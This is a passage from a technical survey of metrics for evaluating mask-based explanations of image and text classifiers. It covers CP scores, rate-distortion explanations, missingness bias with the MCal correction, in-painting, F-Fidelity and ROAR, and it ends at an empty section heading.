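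The score's numerator counts only added edges. False colours add nothing to it, and neither do figures made of original edges, such as CartoonX's cat. A score near 0 therefore rules out only added edges that the detector can find.

### Rate-distortion explanations

The CP score combines how much of the input an explanation keeps with how much the classifier's output changes. An older framework, from *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), keeps these two quantities separate and treats choosing a mask as lossy compression. In compression, the rate is the amount of data stored and the distortion is the error in the reconstruction. Here the rate is the number of features kept, and the distortion is the error in the classifier's output.

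Let S be the set of kept features. The framework builds an input y that agrees with x on S and takes random values elsewhere. The expected distortion is

D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ]

The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable distortion, and the rate-distortion explanation is the smallest set that stays within it. Its size is

R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

Suppose a classifier has four binary features and outputs 1 only if the first two are both 1. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and a fair coin determines the value of each hidden feature. Keeping the first two features gives a distortion of 0. Keeping only the first changes the output to 0 half of the time, so the distortion is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Keeping none changes the output three quarters of the time, so the distortion is ½ × ¾ = 0.375. R(ε) is 2 for ε below 0.25, 1 for ε from 0.25 to just below 0.375, and 0 for ε of 0.375 or more.

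The squared error has two parts:

D(S) = ½ (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ Var[f(y)]

A mask therefore has to keep the average output close to the original and the output stable from one random filling to the next. Suppose f(x) is 0.8. A mask whose output is always 0.6 has a distortion of 0.02, and so does a mask whose output is 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. The ShearletX objective contains only the average probability, so the unstable mask would score better.

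Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case. Macdonald and colleagues show that the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that researchers assume to be much harder than NP. They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation unless P = NP. For an input with d features, keeping the entire input already guarantees a set within a factor of d of the smallest one, and no efficient algorithm can improve that guarantee to d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1, again unless P = NP.

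Their proof builds a classifier from a logical formula that may or may not be satisfiable. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every bit in a long additional list is 1. The input to explain consists entirely of ones. Each variable of the formula is the AND of many input bits, so a variable whose bits are random is almost certainly false. If some assignment satisfies the formula, it is enough to keep the small set of bits belonging to that assignment's true variables, since the random filling makes the others false. If no assignment does, only the long list can produce a 1, and nearly all of it has to be kept. An algorithm that could roughly estimate the size of the smallest sufficient set could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

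This result covers Boolean circuits that a moderately large neural network can imitate. It does not show that ordinary photographs and trained classifiers are equally hard, but it does explain why the practical method gives up the exact definition. Macdonald and colleagues allow mask values s between 0 and 1 and minimize

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

Here a penalty weight λ replaces ε. The optimizer balances distortion against size, so the user no longer knows in advance how large the distortion will be. The method avoids drawing many random fillings by approximating the means and variances layer by layer, treating each layer's inputs as normally distributed.

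Macdonald and colleagues tested the resulting rankings by starting from a random image, restoring the original pixels from most to least relevant, and plotting the distortion. The plot approximates the whole trade-off between rate and distortion. On 50 handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster for their method than for seven others, including LIME and SHAP. On 50 colour photographs from the STL-10 dataset, their method's distortion fell fastest while few pixels were visible, but it was not the lowest throughout. They expected this pattern because their method optimizes for small sets of pixels and barely ranks the rest.

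*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) generalized the approach to other representations of the input and applied it to audio and to physical simulations of cities. In CartoonX, the wavelet version, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues reverse the exact problem by fixing the number of coefficients and minimizing the distortion. They also show why the representation matters, using an imaginary classifier with two inputs. Keeping only one Cartesian coordinate leaves the output unstable, but keeping one polar coordinate is enough to stabilize it. Whether an explanation counts as small therefore depends on the representation, which makes it difficult to use a score to compare methods that use different ones.

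### A ratio instead of a constraint

Kolek and colleagues define the CP score as

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

The numerator is f(x̂)/f(x), the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. The denominator compares the masked image with the original, and they calculate it in three ways:

- CP-Entropy uses the entropy of the coefficients in the method's own representation: pixels, wavelets or shearlets.
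- CP-ℓ1 uses the sum of the absolute coefficients in that representation, ‖m⊙c‖₁ / ‖c‖₁.
- CP-ℓ1 Pixel uses the sum of the absolute pixel values, whatever the representation.

Suppose an image consists of four equal coefficients. If keeping one of them preserves 75% of the class probability, CP is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If keeping two preserves all of the probability, CP is 1/0.5 = 2. The first explanation scores higher even though it loses a quarter of the probability. Under a rate-distortion constraint, the number of coefficients needed depends on the distortion limit ε, which the user sets. If the original probability was 0.8, keeping one coefficient reduces it to 0.6, a distortion of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The explanation therefore needs two coefficients if ε = 0.01, but only one if ε = 0.03.

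CP leaves no room for that choice. Halving the retained information improves the score whenever the probability falls by less than half. A plausible set of masks for one image shows the consequence:

| Information kept | Class probability retained | CP | Probability retained minus information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 8.0 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 70% | 7.0 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 0.75 |
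| 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 0.70 |

The mask that lost most of the prediction has the best CP. The smallest mask that retains at least 90% of the probability is the 20% mask, and subtraction also selects it here. When the first few coefficients restore more probability than later ones, as is common, the ratio favors very small explanations.

Keeping one of 100 equal coefficients and 5% of the probability gives a CP of 5, while keeping 25 coefficients and all of the probability gives only 4. In the two ℓ1 versions, the ratio can grow without limit as the mask approaches zero, because a classifier gives every class some small probability even for a black image.

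The numerator can also exceed 1. If the classifier's confidence is 40% on the original and 80% on the explanation, the retained probability is 2, and CP is twice that of an explanation that matches the original output. Under a rate-distortion constraint, this increase would be as large an error as a fall from 40% to 0%.

Finally, the ℓ1 versions can give a high score to a mask that doesn't favor any part of the picture. If every mask value is 0.1, the picture becomes ten times darker and the retained information is 0.1. If the classifier still gives the darker picture 80% of the original probability, CP is 8. The entropy version avoids this problem because it depends only on the relative sizes of the coefficients, but this leads to other problems.

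### What coefficient entropy measures

To calculate CP-Entropy, one squares each coefficient to get its energy and divides by the total energy, so that the results add up to 1:

p_i = |c_i|² / Σ|c_j|²

The entropy of these shares is H(c) = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and the retained information is

exp H(m⊙c) / exp H(c)

The exponential of the entropy, which Kolek and colleagues call the extent, behaves like a count. Four equal coefficients have an extent of 4, and a single nonzero coefficient has an extent of 1. An image with only one nonzero coefficient has an entropy of 0, so without the exponential, the ratio's denominator would be 0.

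Because the calculation rescales the energies after masking, hiding a coefficient can increase the result. For example, four coefficients with energy shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.168 and an extent of 1.18. Deleting the largest one leaves three equal coefficients, whose extent is 3. The "retained information" is then 3/1.18, or about 250%, even though the mask removed 97% of the energy. The score is therefore not a true fraction. For the same mask, CP-ℓ1 gives 0.3/1.285, or about 23%.

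This can happen with ordinary photographs. In a photograph's wavelet representation, a few coarse coefficients hold most of the energy because they describe the large areas of light and dark. An explanation that discards them and keeps a fine texture, such as fur, may therefore have a higher extent than the photograph. CP-Entropy would then penalize the explanation as though it retained more information than the whole photograph contains.

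Kolek and colleagues measure entropy in each method's own representation because images have fewer large coefficients in wavelets and shearlets than in pixels. Dividing by the original's extent is supposed to correct for this, but the correction is incomplete. For example, a row of four white pixels, 1, 1, 1, 1, has an extent of 4 in pixels but only 1 in Haar wavelets, where it has a single nonzero coefficient. The explanation 1, 1, 0, 0 has two equal nonzero values in both representations, so its extent is 2 in each. Its retained information is therefore 0.5 in pixels and 2 in Haar wavelets. If it keeps the full class probability, its CP-Entropy is 2 in pixels and 0.5 in Haar wavelets.

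Masked shearlet coefficients are generally not the coefficients of the resulting image, so their entropy describes what the optimizer adjusted rather than the image the user sees. Only CP-ℓ1 Pixel measures all explanations on a common scale, but it is also biased, because a black object on a white background contributes almost nothing to the sum.

None of the three denominators is mutual information, which measures how much information a feature carries about the class across many images. Coefficient entropy treats the energies of a single image as probabilities, so it is high when the energy is spread evenly, regardless of what the image shows.

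A hypothetical dataset has two equally likely classes, and every image has four coefficients of the same size. The first coefficient is positive for one class and negative for the other, while the signs of the other three are random. The first coefficient carries 1 bit of information about the class and each of the others carries 0 bits, but keeping any one of the four gives the same retained information, 0.25. The class affects the CP score only through the numerator, which is one classifier's response to one masked image.

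An objective that uses mutual information would look different. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, start from the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data while keeping what predicts a label. With T for the masked input and β for the weight on prediction, the aim is to minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;C)

The first term measures how much T reveals about the input, and the second measures how much it reveals about the class. In practice, however, Singh and colleagues calculate the score by replacing these terms with the area of the mask and the accuracy of the classifier.

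### Four mask methods on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues applied both their scores to 500 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. They compared ShearletX, WaveletX, the 2019 smooth pixel mask with a visible area of 20%, and a pixel mask without any smoothness constraint. The optimizer started with everything visible and took 300 steps for every method except the smooth mask, which has its own software. The sparsity weight λ₁ was 1 for both ShearletX and WaveletX, while λ₂ was 2 for ShearletX and 10 for WaveletX.

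The smooth masks had hallucination scores very close to 0, which was almost certain in advance because they have no sharp borders to add. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher on average, with ShearletX slightly ahead. The unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores, and their worst cases were far worse than those of the wavelet and shearlet masks. Each plot has a line at 20%, where the number of artificial edge pixels is a fifth of the number of edge pixels in the original image. The line is a visual guide, not a limit based on how classifiers or viewers behave. Kolek and colleagues judge from the barn photograph that a score around 0.01 means very few visible artificial edges.

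These results support the claim that the theorems hold approximately for digital images. The strongest evidence is the contrast with unconstrained masks, which is so large (the plots have logarithmic axes) that the detector or one-pixel shifts are unlikely to explain it. The small difference between ShearletX and WaveletX is less certain.

ShearletX also had higher CP scores than WaveletX and the smooth masks in all three versions. Part of this advantage comes from what each method optimizes. ShearletX and WaveletX both reward class probability and penalize the sum of absolute pixel values, the two quantities in CP-ℓ1 Pixel. The smooth mask has to keep exactly 20% of the picture, even when a smaller part would be enough. If the visible part is as bright as the rest, it retains 0.2 of the image's ℓ1 norm, and the CP-ℓ1 Pixel score can't exceed 5 unless the class probability rises above the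 original.

At a visible area of 5%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 20. Kolek and colleagues repeated the comparison with visible areas of 5%, 10% and 20% for both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network designed for phones. ShearletX kept its advantage each time, so the area limit alone does not explain the result. The finding fits their argument that a shearlet mask can drop irrelevant details next to relevant ones.

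The comparison still depends on one setting of the sparsity weights, and Kolek and colleagues note that many others are possible. Stronger penalties would produce smaller explanations and, as the table of hypothetical masks shows, might raise CP while lowering the retained probability. The means in the plots are also sensitive to extreme cases. If nine images have a CP of 2 and a tenth has a CP of 100 because almost nothing in it is visible, the mean is 11.8. Plotting retained probability against retained information for each method, as Macdonald and colleagues did with distortion, would avoid both problems.

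The unconstrained pixel masks, which had produced the artificial barn, scored highest on CP-Entropy even though they had the most artificial edges. Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because of their hallucination scores. A sparse pattern that activates the class scores well because it makes the numerator large and the denominator small, and the formula counts class probability the same whether it comes from the photograph or the mask.

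Kolek and colleagues themselves say that a higher CP score means a better explanation only if there are no artifacts. They check for artifacts with the hallucination score, which detects only added edges. A method could pass this check while adding false colours or soft shapes, and these would then raise its CP score, as the barn did. Excluding a whole method is also a coarse remedy. A stricter procedure would set a limit on the hallucination score in advance, discard each explanation above it, and report how many each method lost before comparing CP scores.

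ShearletX takes 54 seconds per image on MobileNetV3-Small, a small network, so a comparison on 500 images takes seven and a half hours. WaveletX takes about an hour for the same number of images. On the same network, LIME took 5.22 seconds per image, and Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses a single backward pass through the network, took 0.13 seconds.

### Other ways to score size and faithfulness

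*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) builds on CartoonX and ShearletX but ranks wavelet coefficients by their gradients instead of optimizing a mask. Its main evaluation uses this ranking to compute insertion and deletion curves, which don't directly measure added edges, and includes neither the hallucination score nor CP. On 1,000 ImageNet images, one version of the method had an area of 0.447 under the insertion curve and 0.049 under the deletion curve, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM.

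*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) bounds the visible region with a single smooth closed curve that has few parameters, because an optimizer with too much freedom can reach adversarial solutions. Such a mask cannot form a picture of a barn, but it also fits elongated objects poorly.

Their evaluation also uses entropy, but unlike CP, it calculates entropy from the attribution values instead of the energies of the image, so a bright background does not affect it. They report entropy separately from faithfulness, which measures how much removing highly rated regions changes the prediction. For a supervised ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, their contours had an entropy of 8.878 and a faithfulness of 0.050, compared with 9.445 and 0.090 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The contours were therefore more compact but less faithful. If the entropies use natural logarithms,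 the extents are about 7,200 pixels for the contours and 12,600 for Grad-CAM++. Dividing faithfulness by extent would then put the two methods within about 2% of each other and hide this difference.

Singh and colleagues combine size and faithfulness by subtraction. Their score, MSI, takes a base score for the prediction and subtracts the fraction of pixels that the mask marks as relevant. They compare a tight mask and an oversized one for the same digit image:

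| Mask | Insertion | Deletion | Base score | Fraction of pixels | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.981 | 0.118 | 0.864 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| Oversized | 0.986 | 0.118 | 0.868 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

Insertion and deletion barely distinguish the two masks, while MSI separates them clearly. Dividing the base score by the fraction of pixels would also separate them, giving 3.5 for the tight mask and 0.98 for the oversized one. Subtraction works better for very small masks, because reducing the visible area from 2% to 1% adds only 0.01 to MSI but doubles the ratio if the prediction stays the same. However, subtraction always treats one percentage point of area as equal to 0.01 of the base score, whether or not a user would weigh them that way.

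Unlike CP, the base score gives some protection against artifacts. Half of it is based on the accuracy on the kept region minus the accuracy on everything else, and the other half makes a similar comparison over a range of thresholds. If a mask forms an artificial barn from a few pixels, most of the real barn remains in the hidden part. The classifier would recognize a barn in both parts, so the difference would be close to 0. The same calculation also penalizes an artifact-free mask that shows one of two barns in a photograph, because the classifier would still predict a barn from the other one alone.

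MSI depends on the threshold that separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. Singh and colleagues suggest searching for the threshold that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset. Researchers comparing explanation methods would need to choose the threshold on images not used in the comparison, because taking the maximum over many thresholds favours the method whose MSI varies most with the threshold.

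## When masked inputs fall outside the training data

Hiding part of an image may lower the class probability because it removes evidence or, as Hooker and colleagues objected, because the masked image is unlike the training data. In their control experiment, this mismatch accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the usual account of this problem. They argue that when masking lowers a trained classifier's output, the cause is never ambiguous, because the features changed and the output changed with them. In their view, asking what the classifier would have predicted if it had been trained on masked inputs means asking about a different classifier.

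People expect an importance score to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence. But if the replacement for a masked input never occurred in training, the model had no chance to learn from it, so the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues object that the resulting explanation is "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

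Suppose BERT, a language model, is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word "terrible" with BERT's mask token leaves an input containing only that token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Two training runs might both give "terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but give the mask token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. The importance of "terrible", measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.35 in one run and 0.75 in the other, even though the two models agree about the word.

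### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16×16-pixel patches in the images given to a ResNet-50 and removed the same patches from the input to a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can drop some without replacing them.

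As the number of black patches grew, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". At least the first two describe the pattern of black squares better than they describe the photographs. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were masked first, and by the time a quarter of the image was hidden, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer usually kept its label or moved to a related one. Part of this difference comes from the network rather than from dropping tokens, because a transformer with blacked-out patches also did much better than the ResNet.

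The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and its top-ranked patches agreed across colours hardly more than random selections did. They then removed the top patches according to four rankings: LIME's for that ResNet, LIME's for a ResNet trained from another random seed, LIME's for the transformer, and a random one. All four sets of removals changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. A version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game that used black as the replacement also did no better than chance on this test.

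Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but partly because blur leaves some evidence of the class in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the class of a completely blurred image.

### The bias as a KL divergence

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, turn the shift into a number. Let p(c) be the fraction of clean inputs to which the classifier assigns class c, and q(c) the fraction after each feature has been hidden at random with some fixed probability. Missingness bias is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

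D(q‖p) = Σ q(c) log₂ [q(c) / p(c)]

It is 0 when the frequencies match and grows as they move apart. Suppose a classifier labels 50% of clean brain scans "tumour", but only 20% of masked ones. Then

D(q‖p) = 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) = −0.264 + 0.542 = 0.278 bits

Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who instead reported the entropy of the predicted classes. The two measures are equivalent when clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, as they roughly are on ImageNet, because D(q‖p) then equals log₂ K − H(q).

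The measure does not detect changes in predictions that cancel out across classes. If masking changes 20 of 50 "tumour" predictions to "healthy" and 20 of 50 "healthy" predictions to "tumour", each class still makes up 50% of the predictions and the bias is 0, although 40% of the predictions have changed. The measure also does not detect a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.51, because it counts only the most likely class.

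A positive value does not prove that anything is wrong, either. Suppose 40 of 100 scans show a tumour, and the masks completely hide it in 20 of them. Of the 80 scans with no visible tumour after masking, only 20 contain one, so a perfect classifier should label all 80 "healthy". The share of "tumour" predictions falls from 40% to 20%, which gives a bias of 0.132 bits caused entirely by lost evidence. The KL divergence therefore mixes the two causes it is supposed to separate, at least when one class means that something is absent.

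Sridhar and colleagues provide better evidence with an example in which the tumour remains visible. Their vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", and did so again when given only part of the relevant region. When they blacked out irrelevant regions instead, the label changed to "healthy". Across scans, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" even when the masks spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

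### An affine correction of the logits

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier as it is and corrects its logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. For a list z of m logits, the correction is

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is an m×m matrix and b a list of m offsets. With four classes, as in the brain-scan dataset, this is 20 numbers.

A masked scan with a visible tumour might have logits of 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.8 for "healthy", which give a tumour probability of 0.31. Adding 1.2 to the "tumour" logit raises that probability to 0.60. For a healthy scan with logits of −1.0 and 2.5, the same addition gives a tumour probability of only 0.09.

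To find W and b, Sridhar and colleagues pair each input x with a masked copy x′. The training target y is the class the original classifier predicts for x, so the true label is not involved. With r = R(f(x′)), where f here returns logits, the loss for one pair is the cross-entropy

−r_y + log Σ exp(r_j)

Every r_j is linear in the unknown entries of W and b. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it remains convex when its inputs are linear in the unknowns. Adding the linear term −r_y and averaging over pairs preserves convexity, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

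Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that training always reaches the same optimal solution. Adding the same number to every entry of b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many solutions are equally good. The guarantee also applies only to the cross-entropy, not to the KL measure. Gradient descent cannot minimize the KL measure directly because the predicted class changes in jumps.

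The two are nevertheless closely related. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each offset is 0, so the average corrected probability of a class on masked inputs equals the frequency of that class among the clean predictions. MCal therefore comes close to matching class frequencies by construction, and a low KL value afterwards is weak evidence that the explanations have improved.

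### Results against heavier remedies

The study used eight medical datasets. Three contain images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two contain exam questions, and three are tables of patient data. The classifiers were a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees. To mask inputs, Sridhar and colleagues replaced image patches with black, words with a special string, and table entries with their average.

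On one image dataset, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Using the average colour instead of black reduced it to 0.097, and a transformer that ignores hidden patches reduced it only to 0.150. XGBoost's built-in treatment of missing values increased the bias on two datasets. Retraining was more competitive with MCal, and on the brain scans it had the lowest bias of all methods, 0.00067.

The small gain from ignoring hidden patches is surprising because *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) holds that a transformer can discard tokens without causing any missingness bias, and Jain and colleagues found almost none on ImageNet. One possible explanation is that a medical image looks healthy when its abnormality is hidden. Part of the remaining 0.150 would then come from lost evidence, which no architecture can recover.

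The comparison with retraining also favours MCal, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features, from none to 15/16 for images, while the retrained model had to handle all fractions at once. When MCal used one correction for all fractions, it usually did worse than retraining. Its practical advantage is that fitting took at most five seconds in their tests of different training set sizes.

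Sridhar and colleagues also found that, on the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores with the corrected classifier than with the original. But the corrected classifier is trained to give masked inputs their original label, which should improve sufficiency for any feature ranking. Testing a random ranking on the corrected classifier would show how much of the improvement is due to LIME and SHAP. Sridhar and colleagues also count a lower comprehensiveness score as an improvement because it indicates a more robust classifier, whereas DeYoung and colleagues take a high score to indicate a good explanation.

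### Which classifier the explanation describes

An explanation made with MCal describes the original network together with its correction. If LIME works on logits and there is only one correction, the corrected attribution for a class is a weighted sum of the original attributions for all classes, with the weights in the corresponding row of W. This is because LIME fits a linear regression, whose coefficients add and scale in the same way as the outputs it predicts. The offsets b affect only the regression's constant term.

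In the tumour example, adding 1.2 was enough to correct the label, but it would not change LIME's ranking of the patches, because a constant bias in the logits does not affect that ranking. Softmax is not linear, so the same bias would distort attributions based on probabilities. A bias that varies with the number of hidden patches can distort both the ranking and the probability-based attributions.

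MCal stays closer to the original classifier than retraining does, since it can recombine the logits but cannot learn new visual features. The objection that a retrained model is not the one being explained, which Jain and colleagues share, therefore applies less strongly to MCal. For example, if a hospital keeps using the original classifier for its diagnoses, the explanation describes a closely related model rather than the one in use. Using the corrected classifier for the diagnoses avoids this problem.

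A more plausible explanation is not necessarily more faithful to the model. When Sridhar and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o-mini on a medical exam question, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by the drug cyclophosphamide. A doctor might find this explanation convincing, but the original model may have relied on other words. Sridhar and colleagues say the example needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

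### In-painting can restore the evidence

In-painting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with content that fits the visible pixels, so the classifier receives a complete image. Averaging the classifier's output over many fillings approximates the conditional average that Sarpong and Commey describe.

A better generator can restore more of the removed evidence. If a mask hides a dog's snout, a good generator will paint another snout, and the class probability will barely change. The snout then looks unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. In the preservation game, two visible ears might be enough for the generator to complete the dog. The high class probability would then partly reflect what the generator has learned about dogs. Kolek and colleagues used noise in ShearletX to avoid this. A poor generator restores less, but its pictures may be as far from the classifier's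 training data as an image with a black rectangle over it.

Whether restoring a masked feature is an error depends on whether the attribution is meant to describe the data or the classifier. If the rest of a dog already implies a snout, the snout adds little information about the class in the data. In-painting correctly shows this, but it misidentifies which pixels this particular classifier used.

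Hase and colleagues tested the equivalent for text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two datasets, hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five replacement methods. The best two were the mask token and an attention mask, which prevents the network from using the hidden words. Another method, which averaged the prediction over words proposed by a language model, was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best one.

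Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the inputs are. Every method hid the same words, so they attribute the differences in accuracy to how those words were replaced. But generated words can also supply false evidence. If "terrible" is hidden in "a terrible film", a language model may well propose "great", which produces a familiar sentence with the opposite meaning.

### Training on random masks

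Another solution is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues add a randomly masked copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label and between 5% and 50% of the words still visible. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

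Explanation scores often became worse when models were trained with masks. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best search method reached a sufficiency of −1.65 points on ordinary models and 14.16 on models trained with masks, where lower is better. Hase and colleagues explain that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find a subset of words that drives the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The ordinary models' better score was therefore at least partly a masking artifact.

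Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, use a fine-tuned copy of the classifier only for evaluation. They start from a definition of a good explainer. Among all explainers whose masks M have at most a given average size, it is the one that minimizes the total variation distance

d(P(Y|X), P(Y|X⊙M))

which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If the full input gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, and the masked input gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The formula uses the true distribution of the data, but Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a statement about the classifier's output. It therefore leaves open which of the two senses of evidence it means. Since the true distribution is unknown, they replace the distance with a test based on accuracy.

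F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements randomly removed. Because the masks do not come from an explainer, the same fine-tuned model can be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains a new model for each. The evaluation then removes a random part of the explanation, but never more than a fraction β of the input's elements. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and β = 0.1, F-Fidelity removes at most 100 pixels, even if the user wants to remove 200 of an explanation's 400 pixels.

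To test the evaluations, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so that the correct order was known in advance. They then compared this order with the one each evaluation produced. In the MoRF results for images below, −1 is perfect agreement and 1 is a complete reversal. Fidelity is ordinary removal, and R-Fidelity removes a random part of the explanation without any fine-tuning.

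| Dataset and attribution method | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher. In the other three rows, R-Fidelity was already perfect, so removing fewer pixels was enough and fine-tuning made no measurable difference. Fine-tuning helped more on sensor data from a boiler, where it raised the LeRF agreement from 0.53 to 0.86 (1 is perfect). On film reviews with an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, nearly all the evaluations, including ordinary removal, recovered the correct order.

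These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise. Comparing two different attribution methods is harder, because their errors are unlikely to be random. The score also comes from the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different features than the original model does. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluation model, and avoid it by explaining the same model they trained on masked inputs.

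Developers who control a model's training can include masked inputs from the start, as some newer systems do. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator and a classifier together on both whole images and images whose hidden parts are filled with noise matching the image's mean and spread. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to reconstruct masked words, so the mask token is a normal part of its input. Neither approach helps with a classifier already in use.

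### Switching off parts of the network

A convolutional network cannot drop patches as a transformer can, because it slides small filters across a complete grid. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) therefore masks the network's activations (its intermediate results) as well as the image. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) extends this idea and requires no additional training.

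Their program, ConvAD, passes the mask through the network alongside the image. After each convolution, it calculates what fraction of the inputs to each activation was visible. If three of the nine pixels under a 3×3 filter were visible, the fraction is 1/3. ConvAD sets the activation to 0 unless the fraction is above a threshold τ. Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0, so ConvAD switches off an activation only if all its inputs were hidden. They prove that when nothing is hidden, the output is identical to that of the original network. The earlier method of Balasubramanian and Feizi does not guarantee this.

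Chanchal and colleagues compared the smallest sets of pixels that were enough to keep an image's label. For a photograph of an ibex, the sets found with ordinary replacement colours all kept the label "ibex" but contained no part of the animal, while the set found with ConvAD contained part of it. To test this more widely, they pasted the selected pixels from 150 images in each of three datasets onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours. ConvAD's selections kept the label more often than the others, by 30–40% on average. When pasted onto photographs of other objects, ConvAD's selections kept the label only about 20% of the time at the strictest confidence setting.

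The plain backgrounds are a fair test of whether a selection depends on one particular fill colour, but they don't show that the network used the selected pixels in the original photograph. ConvAD also requires access to the network's internals, and its current version works only for convolutional networks. Information from hidden pixels can leak through wherever a filter covers both hidden and visible ones, which happens almost everywhere when the mask consists of scattered single pixels.

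Chanchal and colleagues' method moves the replacement value inside the network, where it is always 0, although they say the method removes the need for one. Many convolutional networks already add zeros around the border of each layer, so their training includes zeros beside real activations at the edge of a picture, but not large blocks of zeros in the middle. The network's response to such a block may still contain some missingness bias.

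## When the shape of the mask reveals the class

ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by training new classifiers on masked images. But training favors any feature that predicts the label, including the positions of the replaced pixels. If an attribution method marks different positions in different classes, a retrained classifier can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask.

Hooker and colleagues did not test for this. They made 540 altered datasets from ImageNet and two photograph collections, one of food and one of birds, and trained five networks on each. Three common attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and usually worse. The same was true of SmoothGrad, which averages a method's attributions over noisy copies of the input. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared,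 which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

The comparison with the random ranking may have been unfair, because a mask from an attribution method can contain a lot of information about the class and a random mask contains none. In ROAR, high accuracy after removal counts against the method, so a mask that reveals the class would make any method look worse than random. This cannot explain all the results, because the masks of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also depend on the image. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two seem to remove whole objects, and the outline of a missing object should be easy to recognize.

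### An object on the left or on the right

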